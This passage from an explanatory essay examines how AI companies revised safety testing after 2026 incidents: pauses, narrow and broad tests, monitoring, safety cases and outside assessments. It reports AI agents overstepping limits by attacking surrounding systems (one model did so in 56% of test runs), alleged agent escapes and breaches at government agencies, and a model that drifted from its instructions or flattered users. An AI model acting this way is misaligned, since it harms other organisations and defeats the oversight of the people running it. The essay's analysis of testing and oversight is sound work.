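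Publicity and money may also have influenced the firms. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a model, though that would not explain why OpenAI postponed this particular one.

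All these pressures arrived within about four months, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed to the changes. In its own account, OpenAI gives most weight to the incident and to Astra's abilities. The two-week pause is the easiest change to attribute to the incident, because OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately afterwards.

Formal commitments were a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It weakened that promise in February 2026 but still paused some training that summer. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). That condition weakens the commitment most in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut testing.

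### Narrow tests and broader ones

After a failure, a firm usually starts by adding a check for the same failure. OpenAI added a test for flattery after the GPT-4o update, and xAI promised to review prompts after an unauthorised change to one. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to check whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

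A narrow test is still useful, because a fault that has occurred once can easily return in the next model, but a good score on it proves little about other situations. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the underlying cause, and that developers need evidence from beyond those tests. GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI had called its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its instructions, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at doing so.

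OpenAI later extended monitoring to whole categories of training and use, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employees and from employees to the public. It acknowledged the downside in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company believes that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to go ahead. On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI also wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a goal.

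A public failure can lead to broader testing, but embarrassment alone has rarely done so quickly. Microsoft formed its red team two years after Tay and broadened its methods only when generative AI arrived. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a new test and made some general promises. The largest changes followed incidents in which models harmed another company, at a time when models were becoming far more capable and governments were watching. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the 2026 pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable" slowing instead of "ad hoc decisions".

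### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI has not published the score GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed to pass, so nobody else can tell whether it failed narrowly or badly. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision but said the released information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also warned that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict.

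Launches that went ahead are even harder to learn about. Cancelled models make news, but models that barely passed and testers whom managers overruled do not. Outsiders know about the doubts over GPT-4o only because OpenAI disclosed them. As Semafor pointed out, Microsoft did not at first disclose its chatbot tests in India or what it had learned from them. The forum where Gupta complained has since disappeared, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

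The number of incidents is in dispute. California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 cases involving its agents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. If it is correct, the public record includes only about a third of the failures that might have led OpenAI to change its tests.

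Independent researchers may soon see more. On November 16, 2026, the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes and publishing results. It is voluntary and covers only one developer, so it will not show how an airline, a car dealer or a city tests the chatbot it buys.
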